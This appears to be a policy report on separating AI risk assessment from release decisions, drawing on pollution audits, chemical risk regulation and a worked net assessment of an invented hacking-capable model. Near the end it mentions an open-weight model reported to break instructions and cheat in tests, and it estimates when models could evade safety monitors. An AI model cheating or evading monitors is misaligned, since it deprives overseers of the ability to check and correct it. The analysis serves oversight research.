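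A single government assessor could do the combining. No developer would choose or pay it, and it could apply one standard to every company, test rival models side by side and use intelligence about attackers' plans. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would put this kind of oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. The main danger is that officials could use this power to punish or reward companies. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk four months before the Fable order. Lawfare wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, and even the Center for American Progress allows that the controls may have been legitimate, but nobody can tell without published reasons.

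A government assessor can also be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers do not depend on developers' money, but they rely on Pentagon contracts and so might hesitate to contradict the NSA.

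Only a government can legitimately order a company to withdraw a product, so some official will need that power regardless of who tests the models. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to make the power temporary and subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic has also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Under rules like these, the Commerce Department would have had to publish and defend its grounds for the order of 12 June, which would have given it good reason to check first what other models could already do.

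## Evidence on separation from pollution audits, public health regulation and structured decisions

Proposals for independent AI assessors rest mostly on reasoning about incentives, since nobody appears to have run an experiment comparing different arrangements. Other fields have firmer evidence. In India, economists ran a randomized trial in which factories stopped choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. American and European regulators have spent decades working out how far to separate the scientists who estimate a risk from the officials who act on it. Research on judging the parts of a decision separately is the furthest removed from AI, because it comes mainly from job interviews.

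### Auditors whom the factory does not choose

In 1996 the western Indian state of Gujarat began requiring annual environmental audits of its most polluting factories. A certified private auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney smoke, and reported to the state regulator. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, which suggests that some auditors skipped some of the measurements.

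Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator. From all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions, they randomly chose about half to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. They assigned these plants auditors at random and paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

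Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the colleges' measurements put the true share at 59 percent. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | 73 percent | 39 percent |
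| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19 percent | 14 percent |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29 percent | About 5 percent |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from better incentives rather than a better group of auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator once audits were honest. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up over 70 percent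 of the regulator's actions when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but under 10 percent when it was just above the limit.

The trial can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. Gujarat found the results convincing enough to adopt the reform statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can pick them. Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State* reports that the new rules also require checks on accuracy.

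Under Illinois's new AI law, developers hire their own auditors, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Limits on repeat business and the threat of a ban did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, so a code of conduct may not keep AI auditors honest either.

Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and more than thirty audit firms, while there are only a few leading AI developers and few groups able to assess them. An AI assessor may also need weeks to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time where such learning is expensive. Central payment looks easier. Developers could pay into a fund, run by a government or nonprofit body, that hires the assessors.

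Outsiders could also look for this clustering under the limit in AI companies' test results. One result just under a warning level, like Anthropic's uplift ratio for Claude Opus 4.5, means little by itself. If dozens of published results fell just short of their thresholds, readers would have good reason to distrust the tests. They can look for this pattern only if companies set numerical thresholds in advance and publish the results.

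### The Red Book's distinction

Separating assessors from the decision has a longer history, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the 1970s American agencies began regulating more chemicals that might cause cancer, and their decisions on substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde were bitterly controversial. An industry group proposed that a central panel of scientists outside the agencies should estimate the risks. Congress asked for advice, which an expert committee gave in the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book.

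The committee distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how much harm a substance does, from risk management, which weighs that harm against costs and political concerns to choose a policy. In a full assessment, scientists establish whether a chemical causes a given illness, how the chance of illness rises with the dose, and how much of the chemical reaches people. They then describe the resulting risk and how uncertain it is.

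The committee's first recommendation was that agencies keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between estimating a danger and deciding what to do about it. If people suspect that the cost of a ban has influenced the estimate, they may distrust both the estimate and the decision, even if the suspicion is wrong. The committee wanted agencies to publish a written assessment before every important decision and to state in it which conclusions rested on science and which on policy.

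It nevertheless advised against moving assessment to a separate institution, partly because assessments contain policy choices no matter who writes them. Suppose that 10 percent of rats develop tumors at a high dose of a chemical, and that people receive a thousandth of that dose. If risk is proportional to dose, one person in 10,000 will develop a tumor. If the chemical is harmless below a certain dose and people receive less than that, nobody will. When the data don't show which is right, somebody has to decide how cautious to be. Scientists in a separate organization would still have to make that choice.

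The committee preferred to make such choices in advance, through guidelines that apply to every chemical. According to a 1993 account from the National Academies, this prevents an individual assessor, or a manager who wants a particular outcome, from choosing the assumption case by case. AI companies face a similar choice whenever a test is inconclusive. Anthropic chose stricter safeguards in this situation for Claude Opus 4, as did OpenAI for Astra. A guideline could require that choice every time, so that no company has to decide how to read an unclear result with a launch date approaching.

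The committee also thought that separation would interrupt useful conversations. Assessors have to know which policies officials are considering before they can estimate people's exposure under each one, and officials need to hear from the assessors how uncertain a figure is. Where regulators had relied on outside bodies for assessments, the committee saw delays, as well as assessments that did not match the regulators' priorities. It had also heard concerns that agencies would lose their own scientific expertise, but had not seen this happen.

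The committee's evidence was limited. The agencies it compared differed in many ways besides structure, and the committee relied heavily on its members' own experience. It found that no structure clearly produced better assessments, but this does not show that structure makes no difference.

The committee was more confident about outside review. Agencies that had to consult a panel of independent scientists generally produced good assessments that both the public and the regulated companies accepted. The committee thought the panels' advice should not be binding, but that agencies should have to show they had considered it. Review should come before an agency announces its plans, because agencies listen less afterward, and it should cover decisions not to regulate.

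Both pieces of advice on review would help with AI. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report, for example, came too late to affect the company's next release. The AI equivalent of a decision not to regulate is a finding that a model falls below a capability threshold. Such a finding needs review more than most, because it ends the inquiry under the two-stage process.

The EPA, the American environmental regulator, credits the Red Book with principles it still uses. By 2009, when a new National Academy of Sciences committee wrote *Science and Decisions*, a common complaint was that assessments took too long and gave officials little help in choosing between options. The committee kept the conceptual distinction but added a planning stage, in which officials, assessors and affected groups would discuss the problem and list possible responses. The assessors would then estimate how much each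 would reduce the risk.

An AI company that worked this way would first list its options, such as a general release with filters, a release to vetted defenders only, or a delay, and its assessors would then estimate the risk of each. Anthropic needed this kind of estimate for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it could not have determined which customers could safely have which version from a general verdict that the model was dangerous.

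### Europe's separate food authority

The European Union put risk assessment and regulatory decisions in separate institutions, which the Red Book committee had advised against. Mad cow disease and other food scares of the 1990s had badly damaged trust in official assurances, partly because some of the ministries giving them were also responsible for farmers' interests. Regulation 178/2002 therefore created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses the risks of products such as pesticides, additives and genetically modified crops, using much the same four steps as the Red Book. The European Commission and national governments decide what to allow.

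The regulation leaves EFSA in contact with decision-makers. The Commission, the European Parliament and member states can all ask it for an opinion. The officials who decide must take its opinions into account but may also consider other legitimate factors. If EFSA and a national body disagree substantially about the science, they must resolve the disagreement or publish a joint document explaining it. A similar rule would be useful for AI. When METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the July models had crossed an early-warning line, a joint statement of the evidence in dispute would have helped readers judge who was right.

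Separating risk assessment from decisions has not ended arguments over the decisions. EFSA has repeatedly found genetically modified crops to be as safe as ordinary ones, but national governments have repeatedly failed to reach the majority needed to approve or reject them, leaving the decision to the European Commission. The Red Book committee had expected such arguments to continue even with much better assessments, because people disagree about more than the assessment.

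Separation from the decision also does not guarantee independent evidence. Companies that want approval for a product pay for many of the studies EFSA uses. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, and later that year EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The two bodies asked somewhat different questions, but they also used different evidence, and EFSA's included unpublished industry studies that outsiders could not easily check. Since 2021 companies have had to notify EFSA of the safety studies they commission, which makes it harder to quietly drop one with a bad result. AI developers could register capability tests and jailbreak exercises in the same way, so that readers would know if a company had run five tests and published only the most reassuring one.

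EFSA's experience is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because there is no comparison group in which assessment and decision stayed together. But it does show that a separate assessor can work for more than twenty years on technical products that companies are eager to sell.

### Judging the parts before the whole

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his coauthors Lovallo and Sibony developed the mediating assessments protocol, a method for judging the parts of a decision separately. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, they start from a well-known weakness of job interviews. An interviewer forms an impression within minutes, asks questions that tend to confirm it, and changes it only slowly. They argue that executives do the same when they decide whether to buy a company or where to build a factory.

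Under the protocol, the decision-makers first agree on a handful of important questions. They answer and rate each one on its own evidence, beginning with any that could rule out the whole plan, and nobody argues for or against the plan until all the ratings are on display. If a board is considering an acquisition, for example, one chapter of the staff's report might cover the other company's managers and end with a rating of how strongly that evidence alone supports the deal, regardless of the finances. No formula combines the ratings, and the board's final judgment can still be intuitive.

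The oldest evidence comes from the Israeli Army, where Kahneman noticed in 1956 that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted their later success poorly. He had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability. A simple average of the scores predicted performance better than the earlier overall ratings had. The interviewers' overall judgment after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best. Dozens of later studies have found that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions than unstructured ones.

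The evidence for strategic decisions is much weaker. Members of a venture capital firm that adopted the protocol said it saved time and led to distinctly better decisions on several investments, but they were judging their own choices. Lovallo and his coauthors acknowledge that "quantitative effects will take years to assess".

The interview research supports making separate judgments, but one person can make them all. In the army, the same interviewer scored all six traits. An AI company might therefore get much of the benefit with a single team, if the team had to record its capability finding before anyone saw the jailbreak results. Two teams would make this order easier to enforce, but the interview studies don't show whether two teams would judge more accurately.

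The parts of a release decision also depend on one another more than a recruit's traits do. An interviewer can rate a recruit's punctuality without knowing how sociable they are, but nobody can rate a filter as adequate without knowing what the model behind it can do. A separate safeguards team should therefore report only measurements and leave the rating of adequacy for a meeting with the capability team.

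### The costs of separation

Officials may ignore a separate assessment. Before the trial in Gujarat, the regulator thought the audits were too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. According to a Harvard Kennedy School case study (2016), manufacturers went to court to end the program, complaining that the regulator never did anything with the reports. They lost in 2010, when judges ordered the regulator to ensure the data "does not collect dust in the archives". Better science doesn't necessarily lead officials to use assessments. At a 1991 workshop that the National Academies reported on, one participant said that scientists and fishery managers still communicated poorly and quantitative assessments often had only a marginal influence on decisions.

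Separation can also keep information from people who need it, which is especially harmful when the subject changes fast. AISI studied both capabilities and safeguards and still failed to tighten its own tests in time. Teams that rarely talk would be even more likely to make this mistake. They could reduce the risk by meeting whenever a new model does much better than the last one, without waiting for their final reports.

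Responsibility can become unclear too. If GPT-5.6 had done serious harm after its general release, OpenAI and the government could each have blamed the other, because the government was involved but the company made the decision. The Red Book committee avoided this by making its panels advisory and requiring each agency to state the basis for its own actions. An AI company could do the same by having a named executive answer the assessors' objections in writing before a release.

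These drawbacks are smallest for separation from the decision, provided that assessors and executives keep talking. They are larger for separation from the developer, because outsiders know less about the company and need time to learn, but the Gujarat audits show that the gain in honesty can be large. Separation by subject looks the least worthwhile of the three, because it divides information that somebody has to recombine, and a company can get at least part of the benefit just by recording one judgment before making the next.

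### Findings that depend on checking the answer

The colleges in Gujarat could check an auditor because they could go back and measure the same pollutants at the same place. Each auditor also took many measurements, so cheating was risky. If every reading has an independent one-in-five chance of a second measurement, the chance that the colleges check at least one of k false readings is:

1 − 0.8ᵏ

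If each reading has an independent 20 percent chance of being checked, an auditor who reports ten false readings has about an 89 percent chance of having at least one checked. An AI assessor who slants a single overall verdict faces a 20 percent chance of a check, and could still call any discrepancy an honest difference of opinion.

Some parts of an AI assessment are much easier to check than others.

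| Part of the assessment | Can a second team check it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known attacks that a filter blocks | Yes, within days | The team needs the same version of the model and filter |
| Share of planted misbehavior that monitors catch | Yes | The team needs access to the company's internal systems |
| Hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak | Partly | Results vary with the testers' skill and experience |
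| Uplift in a laboratory trial | Rarely in time | A repeat takes new participants, and newer models may arrive first |
| Number of people who would attempt an attack | No | Nobody can observe most of them |

An accuracy bonus could work well for the first two but could do harm for the last, because an assessor paid for matching a second opinion would have a reason to guess what the other assessor would say.

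The evidence from interviews also depends on the army having been able to compare its ratings with how recruits later performed. AI companies make few major releases, and a release without a disaster is weak evidence that the decision to release was sound. If the risk of a catastrophe were 1 percent a year, there would still be about a 90 percent chance of ten years without one. Companies can learn faster if their assessors also make smaller predictions, such as how long a filter will last before someone finds a universal jailbreak, and then check how often they were right.

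Several of the other measures do not need a checkable outcome. An outside reviewer can find a gap in a written argument without waiting to see whether anyone gets hurt, and a guideline can stop a company from changing its assumptions to suit a particular model. Paying assessors from a central fund should also weaken their reason to please the developer, even for judgments that nobody can verify. But the Gujarat trial is not evidence that central payment works by itself, because every auditor paid from the fund also knew that someone might repeat the measurements.

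## A worked net assessment of one release decision

RAND has adapted Marshall's method from whole armies to single technologies. In *Net Technical Assessment*, Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran (2024) describe a process they designed for the Pentagon and ran 17 times, on subjects from hypersonic missiles to biotechnology.

RAND assesses a technology by comparing it with whatever counters it in a specific situation. Schmid and colleagues reject simply ranking countries by how advanced their versions of a technology are, because a weapon is rarely countered by the same kind of weapon. Missiles are stopped by missile defenses, for example, and cyberattacks by the victim's security. RAND's study of quantum science found that China clearly leads in quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys that exposes any eavesdropper. A ranking alone would have made that lead look alarming, but the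 technology gave neither side much military advantage in RAND's scenarios, partly because it does not stop an enemy from degrading the signal.

AI companies make a like-for-like comparison when they justify a release by pointing out that a rival's model is just as capable. Under RAND's approach, they would instead compare the model with the defenses of the people it could harm.

Each RAND study had three stages. Specialists from other research organizations described the state of the technology, while RAND counted patents and scientific papers by country. At a one-day workshop, military officers, strategists and engineers then worked through three scenarios. They scored each proposed use from 0 to 5, both for military advantage and for how soon it could enter service. Where the scores differed widely, participants explained their reasons and scored again. Some weeks later, intelligence officials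 checked the draft against secret sources. RAND gave a diagnosis without recommendations, as Marshall had wanted, and warned that its findings hold only while the technology and the security situation stay much the same. Findings about AI may therefore hold for only a few months.

### An invented model and its possible users

Suppose a company has finished training Heron, a model that can find unknown flaws in the remote-access software of hospitals and water utilities and turn them into working attacks without human help. The company plans to sell Heron behind filters. Heron and all figures for it are invented for illustration.

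An assessor first needs a question narrow enough to answer. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four expected effects of AI on cyber conflict and concludes that no single answer covers them. For Heron, the question could be whether, over the next 24 months, hospitals and utilities will fix these systems before criminals can use a model this good to attack them.

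The time span of an assessment can change its result. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that AI will probably favor attackers in the near term but may favor defenders later. A danger that looks serious in a two-year assessment might therefore look less worrying in a ten-year one.

Heron would help some attackers much more than others. A novice could attempt attacks that are now out of reach. A ransomware crew that now relies on published software flaws could find new ones, and break into twenty hospitals a month instead of four. A state's hackers would gain less, since they can already find such flaws. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that a skilled, well-funded team can already get into any organization it wants. The assessor should therefore focus on ransomware crews.

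An attacker's money matters as well as their skill. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study that measured hacking tasks by how long they would take a human. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. Task length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so using five times as many tokens increased it by as much as about ten months of progress. A well-funded group may therefore get Heron's results from a weaker model well before a poorly funded group can get them.

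### Protections and the evidence for them

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns that safeguards depend on assumptions about attackers' resources and abilities, and that these assumptions become less reliable as AI agents improve. For each safeguard, an assessor should therefore record how old the evidence is and which model it concerns.

| Protection (illustrative) | Finding | Age of evidence | Quality |
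|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on Heron | Experts needed 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak | 3 weeks | Good, though from one team |
| Monitoring of customers | Staff stopped 8 of 10 planted attacks within an hour | 4 months | Fair, since it concerns an earlier model |
| Security of Heron's weights | Reviewers found no serious gap | 11 months | Weak, since it predates Heron |
| Software makers | Half publish a fix within 20 days of a report | 1 month | Good, from public records |
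| Hospitals and utilities | 90 percent would be ready after 14 months | 2 years | Weak, since the survey left out small operators |

The company knows most about its own filters and least about the hospitals. Suppose finding the flaws takes two of the 14 months, writing the fixes takes one, and testing and installing them takes eleven. If AI halved the time for the first two steps, hospitals would be ready six weeks sooner. Halving the time for testing and installation would save five and a half months. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) also identifies installation as the slow step.

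### How the two sides differ

Attackers can change their methods faster than defenders can. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* relays the argument that a ransomware crew can switch tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Hospitals also need to be more certain of an AI tool's quality than criminals do, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is no standard way to check the quality of such tools.

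Another asymmetry is that early access for defenders can also give attackers some of the same knowledge, because AI makes it cheap to learn from published fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes a test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. If Heron helped software makers publish hundreds of fixes in month 3, criminals with a weaker model could attack every hospital that had not installed them.

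Attack and defense also require different skills. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that one model may be better at discovering flaws while another is better at writing patches or detecting intruders, so a single performance scale will not show who benefits. Both sides need time, however, so an assessor can compare their dates instead.

### The time margin

The time margin is the gap between two dates:

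time margin = date attackers gain a capability − date defenses are ready

If comparable downloadable models arrive in 8 months and critical operators need 14 months to patch, the margin is minus 6 months. Hospitals and utilities would be exposed from month 8 to month 14. The table shows how the margin changes with the arrival and patching dates.

| Comparable downloadable model arrives | Defenses ready in 2 months | In 6 months | In 14 months |
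|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 months | +1 | −3 | −11 |
| In 8 months | +6 | +2 | −6 |
| In 10 months | +8 | +4 | −4 |

Real estimates of the lag cover this whole range. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the downloadable model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models in early December. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found a longer lag for GLM-5.3 in hacking alone. The forum post *How far behind are open models* found gaps of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can train for questions they have seen. The lag on unfamiliar hacking tasks is the most relevant to Heron.

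Anthropic has already run a head start of this kind. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and that a comparable downloadable model arrived about five months after the announcement. On the illustrative schedule for Heron, defenders could find the flaws and write the fixes in five months, but would need another nine to install them.

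The estimate of 14 months is at least as uncertain as the lag. If the downloadable model could arrive in 3 to 10 months and operators could take 10 to 20, the margin is between minus 17 months and zero. The assessor could not say how long the exposure will last, but could say that defenders are unlikely to be ready before the model arrives.

To judge whether defenses are keeping pace, the assessor also needs an earlier margin. Suppose that for last year's model the downloadable copy took 10 months to appear and the operators needed 15, a margin of minus 5. Operators are now a month faster, but the lag has shrunk by two months, so the margin has worsened to minus 6. Real trends in the lag are less clear. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the lag had shrunk for hacking. Across all abilities, Epoch AI estimated it at about three months in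 October 2025 and four in May 2026.

### When a delay helps

Attackers might not have to wait for a downloadable model, because someone could break Heron's filters first. Each date in the margin therefore depends partly on the company:

attackers' date = the earlier of (release date + time the filters hold) and (arrival of a comparable downloadable model)

defenders' date = date defenders get access + time they need

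The next table assumes that the downloadable model arrives in month 8 and that defenders need 14 months. Filters "hold" if they keep attackers out until at least month 8.

| Decision (illustrative) | Margin if the filters hold | Margin if they fail after one month |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets Heron now | −6 | −13 |
| Defenders get it now, the public in 6 months | −6 | −7 |
| Everyone waits 6 months | −12 | −13 |

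With strong filters, delaying general release gains nothing, and making defenders wait too doubles the period of exposure. Saxe has this situation in mind when he argues that attackers prefer downloadable models, which they can use without being watched, so restrictions on closed models mainly take tools away from defenders.

With weak filters, general release would give criminals the ability seven months early. A six-month delay recovers six of those months, but only if defenders work in the meantime. Delaying release beyond month 7 would not help further, because the downloadable model would arrive first. If operators needed only 6 months, a seven-month delay would change the margin from minus 5 months to plus 2.

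A company can also use the delay to improve its filters. If two months of work made them hold for six months instead of one, attackers would have to wait until month 8. With the old filters, the company would have to delay the release by seven months to hold attackers off that long. Johnson says Anthropic's six-week delay to its frontier model has a similar purpose.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) separates "keystone defenders" from "low-maturity critical actors". A large software maker could start using Heron the same day, but a small rural hospital might have nobody to run it and may need a technician more than a model. If both got early access, only the software maker would get a head start.

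### Scenarios and the balance

The arithmetic depends on each side doing what the assessor expects, so the next step is to have people play the two sides. A Red team of people who know the ransomware business could face a Blue team drawn from the company, a software maker and several hospitals. In one scenario, the filters hold until month 8. In another, someone posts a jailbreak in month 1. In a third, Red ignores Heron and uses a weaker model to study the fixes that Blue publishes.

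Suppose the participants score the harm from each scenario on a scale like RAND's. They all give the jailbreak a 4, but their scores for the attacks based on published fixes range from 1 to 5. When they explain their scores, the low scorers say they assumed most hospitals keep remote access behind a second login, and the high scorers say they assumed they do not. Averaging the scores to 3 would have hidden this disagreement, and a national cyber agency could check which assumption is right in a few weeks.

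The assessor can now state the balance by answering Marshall's four questions. Hospitals and utilities have a problem, because they will probably be exposed for about six months, starting in month 8. The margin is a month worse than last year, and the main cause is slow installation. The assessor would not say whether to release Heron.

The statement should also list what would change it. The margin would turn positive if operators could finish within 8 months, and would get much worse if a jailbreak spread soon after release. The readiness date could also slip if defenders are overloaded. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an October wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and cites a report that it had strained the people who respond to cyberattacks. An assessor could check the responders' backlog each month and redo the calculation if it grew.

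The National Academies found no widely accepted framework for measuring how well AI performs attack or defense tasks, or how that performance changes over time. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about Heron, but if they wrote down their dates, they could at least see where they disagreed.

### What a threshold and a safety case would say

A capability threshold would give the quickest answer. Heron can find and exploit unknown flaws without help, so it would cross a typical cybersecurity threshold, and the company would have to apply stronger safeguards before release. A threshold can work when abilities change too fast to survey hospitals. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that success rates in hacking contests rose from 27 to 76 percent between August and November 2025. But a threshold would lead to the same verdict on Heron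 whether operators needed two months or fourteen.

A safety case would examine whether releasing Heron behind these filters adds an acceptable amount of risk, and it could well succeed. The filters keep criminals out until month 8, and after that criminals can use the downloadable model, so Heron adds little risk. The argument could be sound even though hospitals face six dangerous months, because the danger would come from somebody else's model.

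The negative margin therefore does not show that the company should keep Heron off the market. A net assessment is less useful than a safety case for that decision, but more useful for deciding who should get access first and how to use a delay. The government also learns from it about a danger that no single company's safety case has to cover. A thorough safety case could include the hospitals' defenses, but it would still be an assessment of one product.

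A drawback of the method is its preparation time. RAND's specialists spent months preparing for each workshop, and a company with a launch in three weeks cannot start an assessment from scratch. It would have to keep one running and update it for each model.

### Whether a model is an opponent

When people misuse a model, the opponents to assess are the criminals. They choose targets, copy each other's methods and respond when a defense improves. An assessor can study how ransomware crews recruit and get paid, much as Marshall studied Soviet design bureaus. The main objection to using net assessment here, that Marshall studied a rival government with plans, budgets and habits while a model is software, therefore mostly doesn't apply to human misuse.

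The analogy is still imperfect. Criminals have no common leadership, so nobody can read their doctrine and predict what all of them will do. NATO and the Warsaw Pact also had their own tanks, whereas attackers and defenders may use the same model. It would therefore be a mistake to count AI ability as a strength of the attackers alone. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the advantage from AI tools depends partly on how people develop and deploy them.

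The objection is much stronger when a model acts against its developer's intentions. The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* treats an unaligned AI as the attacker and an aligned one as the defender, which makes sense only if the unaligned AI has lasting goals. Current evidence of misbehavior can be explained without them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model violated instructions in tests by Irregular, but a model can break a rule to finish one task without having any goal beyond it. The developer can also retrain the model, whereas the Pentagon had no such control over the Soviet General Staff.

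If a Red team played Heron as a patient schemer, the scenario would assume what the assessor needs to find out. It could still be a useful stress test of the company's monitoring, provided that nobody reads it as a forecast. The time margin is easier to apply here because it doesn't assume that the model has a strategy. An assessor can estimate when models will be able to act without the monitors noticing, and when better monitors will be ready. If models could evade the current monitors in 5 months and the new ones needed 9, the margin would be minus 4 months, whether or not any model wanted to escape notice.

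### Who would write each part

| Part of the Heron assessment | Different people for each subject | One combined team |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers could do | Capability evaluators | The team |
| How long the filters hold | Safeguards testers | The team |
| When a downloadable model arrives | Outside forecasters | The team |
| When operators will be ready | A national cyber agency | The team, with the agency's data |
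| Asymmetries and scenarios | All of them, at a joint workshop | The team, with outside players |
| Time margin and balance | An editor who did none of the testing | The team's leader |
| Release decision | The chief executive | The chief executive |

In RAND's process, outside specialists wrote the technical reports and then joined the officers and strategists in the workshop. Intelligence officials became involved only once there was a draft to correct.

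With Heron, separate authors could easily produce dates based on inconsistent definitions. The forecasters might put the downloadable model in month 8, when it matches Heron's reliability, or in month 5, when it first succeeds occasionally. The agency might call operators ready in month 14, when 90 percent have installed the fixes, or in month 9, when half have. Depending on the definitions, the margin ranges from minus 9 to minus 1 months. An editor who received only the dates might subtract one from the other without noticing the mismatch.

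A combined team would probably notice, but it could also pick the definitions that give minus 1, and the chief executive would see only the result. Agreeing on the definitions in writing before anyone starts measuring can prevent both mistakes.
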